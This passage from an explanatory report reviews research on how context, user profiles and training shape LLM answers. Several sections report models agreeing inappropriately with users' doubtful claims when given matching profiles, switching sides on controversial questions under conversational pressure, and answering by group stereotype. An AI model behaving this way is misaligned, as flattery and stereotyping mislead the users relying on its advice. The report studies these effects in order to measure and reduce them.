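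The models' errors also show why a test needs both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option every time a fact required it, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only those scenarios. But it also chose that option in 18% of its answers to scenarios where nothing required it, so some of its correct answers may have come from a habit of choosing the cautious option.

Spelling out why a fact matters helped the models that tended to miss it. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than with an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. The gain was at most 7 points for the stronger models. The irrelevant clause alone had almost no effect. General instructions, such as telling the model to think step by step or list the necessary conditions, produced a reliable improvement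 in only one of 12 combinations of model and instruction, and that improvement was small (0.04 on the difference in the table).

The form of a fact can also matter. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), three models predicted the next toss after seeing 64 earlier ones, either as a full record or as a summary. When the models answered directly, they treated the record as if it contained only 17 to 30 tosses, and the summary as if it contained 16 to 107. When they reasoned first, they treated both as if they contained 58 to 67 tosses, close to the actual 64. Even with reasoning, they treated a rate stated without a count as if it came from only 3 to 9 tosses. If advice to companies works the same way, "12 of our last 60 customers left over the price" should affect the answer more than "20% of customers leave over the price".

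General background, such as a description of a company as a start-up, gives a model less to work with, as the strategy experiments suggested.

### Documents from the web

Many chatbots can search for documents and put passages from them into the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested whether this widens the range of factual claims people see. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

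The researchers measured variety by the effective number of claims, calculated the same way as the effective number of metaphors earlier. For comparison, they took claims from up to 40 web pages that Google returned for each topic.

| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Models without documents, on average | about 940 |
| Models with documents, on average | about 1,600 |
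| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

The web pages were 18.7% more varied than the best model's answers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports this as GPT-5 being 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure in that direction is about 16%. The true gap is probably larger, because the method used to equalise the samples tends to understate the variety of the web pages. But few people read 40 pages on a topic, and someone who reads only the top result or two may not see more variety than a chatbot user does. Wright and colleagues did not measure whether the claims were true or relevant, so false claims count towards variety as much as true ones.

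Supplying documents raised the average by about 70%, but the gain was larger for general topics and for those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those about other countries. The gain for a country's topics tended to be larger when the web pages about them were more varied (correlation 0.73). Wright and colleagues ran the searches from the United States, which may have left out local sources. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims covered significantly more of the English articles for five of the eight countries they could test, and significantly more of the local-language articles for none.

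Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Patel and colleagues found that models from different companies were becoming more alike. These results can both be true if each model covers more of a topic than its predecessor did, while different companies' models increasingly cover the same parts. Within a generation, larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text.

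*DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) found that retrieving more varied documents does not necessarily make the answers more varied. Even when the passages contain several views, a model tends to pick the one it is most confident in, and it has no record of which views its other answers have covered.

The difference may come from how the two teams supplied the documents. Wright and colleagues varied the wording and shuffled the passages, so each answer could draw on different text. Hu and colleagues studied repeated answers to one question, where the model can keep choosing the same view from the same evidence. Their method has the model list the views it has already given, pick a missing one, search for evidence about it and answer from that evidence. This roughly doubled diversity compared with asking the model directly, with little loss of quality as judged by another model. Part of that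 gain may come from asking for a new view each time, which makes answers more varied even without documents.

### Material that has nothing to do with the question

Unrelated text can supply ideas for a model's answers, even though it adds no evidence about which answer is best. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity, Wong, Goes and colleagues asked four open models for unusual uses of six objects. Some prompts included a short factual text and an instruction to use it. Each model gave 20 answers per object in each condition, and the same four models scored all the answers from 1 to 100.

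| Subject of the added text | A suggested use for a fork | Average novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | Loosening soil around a potted plant | 69.0 |
| Forks | Carving meat, as with early two-pronged forks | 80.8 |
| A related object (a pitchfork) | A makeshift weapon | 81.6 |
| An unrelated thing (Friesian horses) | Teasing tangles out of a horse's leg hair | 81.1 |
| A random thing (the virginal, an early keyboard instrument) | Plucking the instrument's strings | 85.4 |

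The researchers chose unrelated subjects that were as far in meaning from the object as possible. Text about randomly chosen subjects gave the highest novelty scores, but text about the object itself or a related one gave the highest usefulness scores, about 82 compared with 72 without any text. Only text about the unrelated subjects significantly increased the number of different categories among the 20 answers, from 9.4 to 12.4.

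These gains are hard to interpret. Only models scored the ideas, and they may favour answers that resemble their own. The software also sorted answers into categories by their vocabulary, so adding words about horses or keyboards could create new categories without improving the ideas. The fork examples suggest that this is a real problem. Plucking a virginal with a fork is unusual, but according to the answer that proposed it, it would not sound right. The idea came from the added text, which was irrelevant to how anyone might want to use a fork.

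### Earlier answers and mistakes

Text in a conversation can also make a model keep an answer it would otherwise have changed. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pigeonholing* with ten models and ten tasks. In some tests, the user suggested an answer. In others, the model appeared to have already given the same answer up to ten times, with the user repeating the question after each one.

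When the conversation contained wrong answers, the accuracy of three large models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) fell by an average of 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on programming problems. The programming figure may be higher than usual because the researchers chose problems that each model had already failed once. Three small models did worse the more often the mistake appeared, losing 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five.

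The researchers inserted a random wrong option ten times into the prompt for difficult science questions with four options. At least 75% of each small model's wrong answers then repeated that option, compared with the third expected if the model had picked among the wrong options at random.

Even a reasonable earlier answer can make a model's later answers less varied. Nam and colleagues collected 50 responses to each of a set of real users' questions with no single right answer, then repeated the test with one of the model's own responses already in the conversation. The table shows the average number of responses out of 50 that differed in their exact text.

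| Model | No earlier answer | Same answer shown twice | Same answer shown five times | User suggests the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 33.8 | 7.9 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 17.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

Gemini's answers became much less varied. After seeing one answer five times, it gave that same answer in 44 of 50 attempts when asked whether people would buy a pill that flattened the stomach in three days. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, so the effect depends heavily on the model. The first column counts lightly reworded answers as different, so figures near 50 don't mean the models had that many ideas. However, the researchers also found that the answers became less varied in meaning.

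On NoveltyBench, by contrast, models repeated themselves less when they saw earlier answers, but the prompt also asked for a different answer each time. Earlier answers can therefore reduce or increase repetition, depending on the instruction that comes with them.

The three large models also changed sides on controversial questions. They rarely departed from their usual position when asked afresh, but took the opposite side in 18% of answers when the user supported it and in 28% when the conversation showed the model itself supporting it. This kind of responsiveness is unhelpful because the added text contained an opinion but no new facts.

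Asking a model to check a suggested answer may not stop it from adopting a wrong one. In Kawada and Kellis's logic tests, models that correctly rejected an answer when asked to judge it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when solving the problem. Starting a new conversation with the relevant facts but without the failed answer is safer. Nam and colleagues reduced the effect by training small models on conversations with deliberate mistakes, though this did not always help the models correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

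### Testing whether an answer used the facts

A user can't tell from a single reply whether an added fact affected it. To find out, the user has to change the fact and see whether the reply changes.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) develops a broader test of this kind for choices between two options. Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The test first repeats the question ten times, then rewords it or reverses the order of the options. Next it narrows the situation to engineering students, and finally it extends it to high-school students. The table shows when the recommendation first changed for 100 questions.

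| First change in the recommendation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| When repeated or reworded | 25 | 81 |
| When the situation was narrower | 26 | 3 |
| When the situation was broader or merely related | 13 | 1 |
| Never | 36 | 15 |

If a model's recommendation changes when the question is repeated or reworded, the model has no stable preference, perhaps because the options are closely matched. The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for repeating and rewording the question. Two models reported 100% confidence in their recommendations on whether a musician should sell out a small venue or sell 750 tickets in a larger one, but those recommendations changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

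It is often a good sign when a model's advice changes in a narrower situation, because the change shows which fact the user should supply. Advice that never changes is harder to interpret, because it may be right in every situation the researchers tried or it may be a default that the model gives to everyone. Six of the seven models gave more stable advice on questions that people agreed about more, which suggests that much of the stability is justified. But to find out whether a particular answer ignored something important, the tester needs a fact that should reverse it.

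The method of Li and colleagues supplies that part, and the two approaches combine into a simple test:

1. Choose one fact that should change the recommendation, and write down in advance which way.
2. Write two prompts that differ only in that fact.
3. Run each prompt about 20 times, in new conversations with the chatbot's memory turned off.
4. Compare the shift between the two versions with the difference between two sets of identical runs.

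In an invented example, a manager asks a chatbot whether a company should invest in a new product or cut spending. The manager asks about both versions of the company described earlier, one with enough cash for three years and the other with enough for six weeks. As a further check, the manager changes an irrelevant detail in the three-year version by moving the office to another floor.

| Prompt (invented results) | Answers out of 20 that recommend investing |
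|---|---|
| Three years of cash | 17 |
| Three years of cash, run again | 16 |
| Three years of cash, different floor | 16 |
| Six weeks of cash | 5 |

Changing the cash lowers the share of answers that recommend investing from 85% to 25%. Repeating the identical prompt or making the irrelevant change shifts the share by only 5 points. If the cash made no difference, a gap of 60 points or more would occur about once in 3,000 such experiments. The model's responsiveness to this fact, as defined earlier, is about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. The model clearly used the fact, but a manager with six weeks of cash who asked only once would still have a one in four chance of being told to invest.

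Too few runs can mislead. If four of five answers recommended investing with one version of the prompt and two of five with the other, the gap would be 40 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar comparison, using embeddings, for answers that don't fit into two categories. The method measures how far the answers as a group shift when the prompt changes, and how likely a shift of that size would be from ordinary variation. For advice, it is safer to extract the recommendation from each answer before comparing them. Otherwise, a reply that repeats a fact from the prompt, such as "you have only six weeks of cash", but recommends the same investment will look as if it has changed.

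When an added fact doesn't change the recommendation as it should, Hallak and colleagues suggest looking for the stage at which the fact was lost. They divide product advice into six stages: recording the facts, adding assumptions, setting requirements and preferences, listing candidates, removing unsuitable ones and ranking the rest. For example, a parent might ask for a car with at least six seats for under $20,000. If the model recorded the six seats correctly but set the minimum at five, the parent would need to correct the number. If it set the right minimum but failed to list any suitable car, the parent would need to supply more options.

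Correcting one stage may not improve the final answer. Hallak and colleagues gave a Llama model a ready-made list of the facts in 400 car requests, but its recommendations matched cars mentioned by Reddit commenters no more often (22.0% with the list, 22.9% without). Those cars are only a rough standard, since others may suit the same person. The written stages may also leave out considerations that affected the choice. After correcting the seat requirement, the parent would need to run both versions again to see whether the recommended car changes.

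## Telling the model who is asking

Many chatbots receive information about the user as well as the question. This can help a model choose between answers that suit different people. But it can also lead the model to answer for a typical member of the user's age group or profession, who may want something quite different from what the user wants.

### How a chatbot learns about its user

The simplest method is a user profile, a short description of the person that the software places in the prompt. Software can also store memories, which are notes from earlier conversations such as "has two young children". A third method is to search the old conversations and add the passages closest in meaning to the new question. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a version that first decides whether the question needs any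 history and then retrieves three passages. People also reveal a good deal about themselves in the current conversation.

All of this reaches the model as text in the prompt, and the main difference is what that text contains. A profile that lists age, education and occupation mostly places the person in groups, while a conversation can include facts that are true of few other people, such as a plan to leave a job in March to care for a parent.

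### Fitting the person or the group

The earlier formula for responsiveness can separate these two kinds of tailoring. Let P be the person asking, G the group that person belongs to and Y the answer. Then

I(P;Y) = I(G;Y) + I(P;Y|G)

The first term on the right measures how much the answer depends on the group. The second measures how much it differs between people in the same group because of who they are.

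Suppose half of an adviser's clients are under 40 and half are older, and half of each group will need their money within a year. One model recommends shares to everybody under 40 and bonds to everybody else. Another ignores age and recommends bonds to clients who need the money within a year and shares to the rest. Both models score 1 bit of responsiveness, but the first model's score comes entirely from the age group and the second's from differences within the groups. A 30-year-old who needs the money within a year would get bad advice from the first model, even though the advice was based on a true fact about them.

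### A thousand survey respondents

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about matters such as the importance of friends and whether competition is harmful. They selected 1,000 respondents and 55 questions, and asked seven models to answer under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the respondent. In the second, it received a profile giving the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation between a chatbot and a user with those attributes.

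The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's own, averaged over all respondents. They also calculated a homogenisation rate, the share of respondents for whom

distance(m, c) < distance(h, c)

Here m is the model's list of answers, h is the person's own list, and c is the group's centre, the list of median answers to each question. The rate measures how often the model's answers for a person were closer to the group's centre than that person's own answers were. The researchers calculated it separately for groups based on each of the six attributes and averaged the results.

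For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another real person from the same group. That person was closer to the centre about 50% of the time, as expected for two people picked at random.

| Model | Accuracy with no information | Accuracy with profile | Accuracy with dialogue | Homogenisation rate with profile | Homogenisation rate with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
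| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles improved accuracy for five of the seven models, especially the two that were least accurate without them. All five also had homogenisation rates above the human baseline. GPT-5.1 gained only 0.03 in accuracy but moved 80.8% of respondents towards their group's centre. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models became more accurate by replacing individuals with a stereotype of their group.

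That describes the answers fairly well, but a profile gave the models little else to work with. Suppose the five members of a group answer a question with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Someone who guesses 3 for all of them will miss by 1.2 on average. Someone who picks each guess at random from the five answers, to preserve the group's variety, will miss by 1.6 on average. When all you know about a person is their group, the best guess is the group's centre, and making that guess on all 55 questions would give a homogenisation rate close to 100%.

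A high rate is therefore compatible with good forecasting. The danger comes when an assistant treats the guess as a fact about the user. A 57-year-old clerk whose views are unusual for his age and occupation would get answers suited to someone else unless the model was told his views.

The rate also doesn't measure how well the answers fit the person. Suppose the group centre on two questions is (5, 5) and a person answers (2, 9), which is 5 units from the centre. If the model answers (4, 7), both answers are on the person's side of the centre, but the rate still counts this as homogenisation because the model is only 2.2 units from the centre. If the model answers (9, 1), the rate doesn't count it because the model is 5.7 units from the centre, even though both answers are on the opposite side from the person's.

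### Whether the group labels mattered

A model could score a high rate by giving middling answers to everyone, without using the groups. Zhong and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels among the respondents, so that a young person might be labeled as old, and recalculated the rate. They did this 10,000 times for each model and attribute. If the rate with the true labels was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates, it was unlikely to be due to chance.

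Five models, including GPT-5.1, passed this test for all six attributes. Qwen2.5-7B passed for only three, despite a rate of 69.4%, so much of its rate may have come from answers close to the centre of almost any group. The test is good evidence that the other models used the profiles to move answers towards particular groups. But with 1,000 respondents even a modest difference can pass, so the test does not show how much of GPT-5.1's 80.8% came from using the profiles this way.

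The effect may also be worse for some groups than for others. In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) had six models write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. Five of the models wrote more uniform stories about Black people than about White people, and five wrote more uniform stories about women than about men. The randomness of the models' word choices hardly differed between the groups, which may be why changing the temperature had failed to remove the bias in earlier work. The study tested stories about people rather than advice to them, but a model that describes a group more uniformly could also give its members more uniform advice.

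### What a conversation changed

Replacing the profile with a dialogue lowered the homogenisation rate for every model. GPT-5.1's fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, well below the human baseline. Zhong and colleagues argue that a compact label evokes a stereotype, while a conversation presents the same facts alongside individual details that override it.

Software generated these conversations, 1,000 about careers and 1,000 about investments. GPT-5 played the survey respondent, using that person's profile, and a smaller model played the chatbot. Other models kept the conversation on topic and decided when to end it. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The model being tested read up to five exchanges like this, then answered the 55 questions about values.

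GPT-5 knew the respondents' demographic attributes but not their survey answers, so any other details it added were invented. These details could make the simulated user more distinctive, but they could not reveal what the real respondent believed. With a dialogue, the answers of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 moved far from the group centres but were less accurate than with no information. GPT-5.1 scored 0.54 after career conversations and 0.57 after investment conversations, compared with 0.58 with no information.

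The instructions also differed between conditions. The instruction with a profile was to give a personalised response, while the instruction with a dialogue was to adopt the user's perspective and "assume you are me". Some of the change may come from this wording rather than from the conversation.

The researchers shortened the career dialogues for 200 respondents to see how much conversation was needed. The table gives the homogenisation rate at each length.

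| Model | Profile only | One exchange | Three exchanges | Five exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

Most of the demographic facts came up in the user's first message, so the later fall in the rate probably came from the other material. The effect of that material varied widely between models. GPT-5.1's rate barely changed over the first few messages and then dropped sharply, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed close to the group's centre throughout.

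A small check used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, from a collection called PRISM. Compared with profiles, these conversations moved the answers of three of the four tested models 11% to 16% further from the group centres on average. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, showed no clear change. This is better evidence that real conversation weakens the pull of the group, because the details came from the people themselves. However, the check measured only the distance from the centre, so it can't show whether the answers fitted those people better.

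Stored memories can have the opposite effect. When Zhong and colleagues added memories to each profile based on the respondent's real survey answers, such as that the user was sceptical of government, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the model treated these memories as further signs of group membership. That is possible, but they reported only the homogenisation rate for this test, so the memories may also have made the answers more accurate.

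### Useful options that disappear

A profile can also affect which options a model suggests when people ask for open-ended advice. Wang and colleagues combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the models' suggestions across all the profiles into a list of about 20 options. They then used a language model to mark the options that would be useful to each person, and human checkers agreed with its choices 84% of the time. The researchers sampled each personalised response 20 times and measured how many of the person's useful options a model mentioned.

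| Added to the question | Useful options mentioned by GPT-5.4 | Average for 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 81% |
| Passages from earlier conversations | 66% | 55% |
| A profile | 34% | 43% |
| Both | 35% | 40% |

Every model mentioned fewer useful options when it had a profile. Personal advice is meant to narrow the options somewhat, since a person with little time may prefer three well-chosen suggestions to fifteen. The measure counts every useful option equally, so it can't distinguish a model that picked the best three from one that picked the most stereotypical three. Personalised answers may also explain each suggestion at greater length, which would leave room for fewer.

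The size of the loss is also uncertain. In a separate analysis of 800 results, Wang and colleagues estimated that adding a profile lowered the share of useful options by only 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points if the scale runs from 0 to 1. That is hard to reconcile with the average fall of 38 points in the main results.

More worrying is which options disappeared. For each option, the researchers compared how often models left it out for people with a certain attribute and for everyone else, counting only people who would have found it useful:

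difference = omission rate with the attribute − omission rate without it

If models failed to mention counselling to 60% of the men who could use it and 30% of the women, the difference for men would be 0.30. In the real data, omissions varied with gender, age and physical health, among other attributes. Wang and colleagues interpret this as models amplifying social stereotypes. That is reasonable, but people who differ in age also tend to differ in health and income, so this comparison alone can't identify which attribute caused an omission. Changing one attribute in an otherwise identical profile, as in the fact-swap test, would test this more directly.

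Asking the model to consider whether it needed the personal information restored few of the missing options. GPT-5.4 mini mentioned 87% of the useful options when it had only the question, 39% when it also had a profile and retrieved conversations, and 45% when this instruction was added. A simpler remedy is to ask first with memory and personalisation turned off, then bring the resulting options into a conversation that includes the relevant personal facts. This keeps the model from discarding options before the user has seen them, though none of these studies tested it.

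### When a profile makes a model agree

A model can also use personal information to tell people what they want to hear. In one test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in the user's profile, and 94.8% of the responses switched sides.

Agreeing with a user is often appropriate, so a study has to separate the cases where it isn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as inappropriate when a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They generated 3,298 messages, each containing a doubtful claim and designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user. Another model graded the replies, and its verdicts matched those of most human graders in 92% of the 299 examples checked.

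The researchers tested 14 models with several kinds of added text. The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement compared with the message alone.

| Text before the user's message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation in keeping with it | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
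| Long conversations containing personal material, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |

Giving the model somebody else's profile changed the rate very little, so the increase came from information that matched the user's message, not from extra text or simply having a profile. Distance seems to matter too, since the profile had less effect when a 32,000-token conversation separated it from the question.

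The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. These figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the users were fictional and the messages were designed to invite agreement. The comparison between profiles is still sound, since each model received the same messages under every condition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that software should sometimes leave the profile out when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement.

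### When a profile makes a model push back

Personal information does not always make a model more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) took 250 requests for personal advice from Reddit and gave each to nine models, once alone and once with a description of the user. The randomly assigned descriptions covered age, education, employment, personality and other traits.

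A language model judge then compared the two answers and chose the one that more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem. For example, someone who asks how to persuade their partner to move abroad is assuming that the move is a good idea. The judge chose the personalised answer only 26.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the description made no difference, so the personalised answers usually questioned the framing more. Eight of the nine models showed this effect clearly.

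The judge also found the personalised answers more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged or deferential in 70%. A user might therefore mistake a sympathetic answer for agreement, even when the answer challenges the assumption behind the question.

Kelley and Riedl see the pushback as a benefit because the models used the user's traits to offer a different diagnosis of the problem. But the traits were random and unrelated to the person who wrote the question. If a model tells someone that their trouble at work comes from being introverted, it has rejected their framing but may have replaced it with a stereotype. The study did not measure whether the new diagnosis was right.

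Personalisation had different effects on other kinds of request. When users asked whether they had behaved badly in a conflict, it made no consistent difference to how far the models accepted their framing (50.9%). But in debates, after a user strongly disagreed with a model's argument, the judge found the personalised reply more open to the user's position in 73% of comparisons. For one model, Qwen3 235B, this figure was 84% with demographic facts alone and 50% with unrelated text.

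A model that shows openness in one reply will not necessarily change sides in a longer argument. Over ten rounds, Qwen3 did not change sides significantly more often when it had a description of its opponent, but it did when the opponent also used invented personal experiences in its arguments. A person's story is sometimes relevant evidence, but it is a poor reason to change one's mind about whether biofuels reduce carbon emissions.

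These findings are compatible with the increase in inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues paired doubtful claims with profiles that matched them, while Kelley and Riedl paired open questions with profiles of random people. A profile can lead a model to endorse a claim that suits the user's character, but it can also give the model information it can use to question how the user sees a problem. Someone who wants the questioning without the inappropriate agreement could include their circumstances when asking for advice, then have the model check any factual claims in a separate conversation that omits those details.

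### Different reasons for the same advice

So far, personalisation has often changed answers without helping the user. Advice can also be personal and useful even when its conclusion is the same for nearly everyone. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studies Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. The data link investors' conversations with the assistant to their trades and holdings.

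The assistant often recommended index funds. According to *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), an account of the research by Baldinger's doctoral adviser, investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their messages, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. One fund, VTI, which covers nearly the whole American stock market, received 54% of the recommendations.

Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in purchases between those who had started and those who had not. After investors adopted it, the share of their new purchases going into index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points, from about 33%. Investors already turning towards index funds might have been more likely to try the assistant, but a change in its standing instructions provides a further check. In December 2025, the platform told the assistant to recommend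 specific investments more often, and a month later it reversed the change. Gupta reports that index funds' share of purchases rose by 8 points with the instruction and fell by 8 points after the instruction was removed.

The assistant could see each investor's portfolio and used it to explain its advice. Investors were more likely to follow answers that discussed their own holdings, while other personal details had no detectable effect. This is a correlation, and people who ask detailed questions about their portfolios may already be readier to act. Still, it suggests that relevant facts persuade people more than a general impression that the assistant knows them.

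Suppose one investor has most of her savings in a single technology company and another owns shares in eight banks. Both would be safer with a broader range of companies, so a good adviser might recommend the same fund to both. The first needs to hear about the risk of relying on one company, and the second about the risk of a banking crisis. If we compared only the names of the recommended funds, the adviser would seem to ignore the differences between the investors, even though the advice follows from the facts in each case.

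The assistant could still be tailoring its explanations without tailoring the advice itself. Testing this would require an investor for whom the usual advice is wrong, such as someone who already has enough of the fund or will need the money in six months.

Baldinger's results do suggest that the common advice suited many of the people who received it. She estimated how much expected return investors were giving up, at their level of risk, by diversifying too little. Adoption reduced this loss by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points for investors with the least diversified portfolios.

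However, models do not always steer people towards diversified investments. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several models for stock recommendations every day and got undiversified portfolios, chosen mainly from companies getting a lot of media attention. Asking for stocks leaves a model less room to suggest a fund, so a person who asks what to do with their savings may get much better advice than someone in identical circumstances who asks which shares to buy.

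Investors who should buy the same fund may still need different amounts of it. The 30-year-old and the 70-year-old from the beginning could both use a fund that covers the whole market, but the older one should probably put much less into it. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models with 64 investor profiles and found that the models generally adjusted the riskiness of their portfolios to important characteristics of the investor. Those characteristics included the investor's attitude to risk, so a model could do well on such a test while relying mostly on that detail, which GPT-4o mostly relied on in Ross and Lo's experiment.

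## Changing the model instead of the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the failure of a sampling setting doesn't show that retraining would succeed. The choice between prompting and retraining matters in practice because anyone can change a prompt immediately and at almost no cost, but only the developer can retrain a commercial model.

Other researchers have tested training methods, most of which are of two kinds. One rewards answers that are both good and unlike the model's other answers. The other trains the model to match a target, such as the spread of replies to a national survey.

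### Choosing which answers to learn from

Preference tuning often uses pairs of answers, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other. In a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer samples several answers, scores them with a model that predicts people's preferences, and pairs the best with the worst, so training doesn't reward an unusual answer that scores almost as well as the best.

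Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only the choice of pair. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt.
2. Score each answer for quality.
3. Put the answers near the top of the range of scores in one group and those near the bottom in another.
4. Train the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the top group to the most ordinary answer in the bottom group.

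The developer decides how wide the groups are. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the setting is 30%, any answer that scores 7 or more can be chosen. At 0%, the method is ordinary DPO. An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability or if it contains words that are rare in the pool.

In one task, a model had to invent a person's first name, birthplace and job in a fixed format. Llama 3.1 8B used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the number of different names, places and jobs in 10,000 attempts, as an average share of the valid answers.

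| Model | Different values | Answers in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama after DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Llama after DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper calls this a 45.6% gain over DPO, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the share is more than six times DPO's. Quality scores hardly changed. However, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that the variety would carry over to other prompts.

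A second task did test the model on new prompts. The researchers trained it on 5,000 story titles to suggest five words for a story, then tested it on 1,000 other titles. At the 30% setting, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality scores were 6.4% lower. When a Llama model without this training turned the suggestions into full stories, the stories based on DivPO's words contained only about 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. Some of that drop is unavoidable because all stories share common words. Word counts also don't measure whether the plots differed.

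### A reward for being good and different

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to decide which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

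Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time, and each gets a quality score out of 10.

| Answer | Quality | Share of others that differ | Combined reward | Quality minus average | Combined reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 8 | 2/3 | 5.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| A river, reworded | 8 | 2/3 | 5.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
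| A thief | 7 | 1 | 7.0 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| A muddled image | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | −3.5 | −2.2 |

Training would favour the river if it rewarded only quality, but the combined reward favours the thief. It still makes the muddled image less likely, because an answer can't make up for poor quality by being different.

The advantage of a rare answer shrinks as it becomes common. If the model chooses only between the river, with probability p, and the thief, the river differs from a share 1 − p of the other answers on average. The two rewards are equal when

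8(1 − p) = 7p

which gives p = 8/15, or 53%. This ignores the penalty for departing from the starting model. Under the ordinary preference-tuning formula, a small lead in quality can give one answer nearly all the probability, but here it produces a nearly even split.

The method can only reward an answer that appears in the sample. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in a sample of eight about 8% of the time. If all eight answers mean the same thing, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This kind of training therefore relies on the same rare answers that a better prompt can elicit.

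Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user requests. They counted different answers with NoveltyBench. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers, adjusting for length.

| Training | Different answers, 8B model | Quality, 8B model | Different answers, 70B model | Quality, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
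| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

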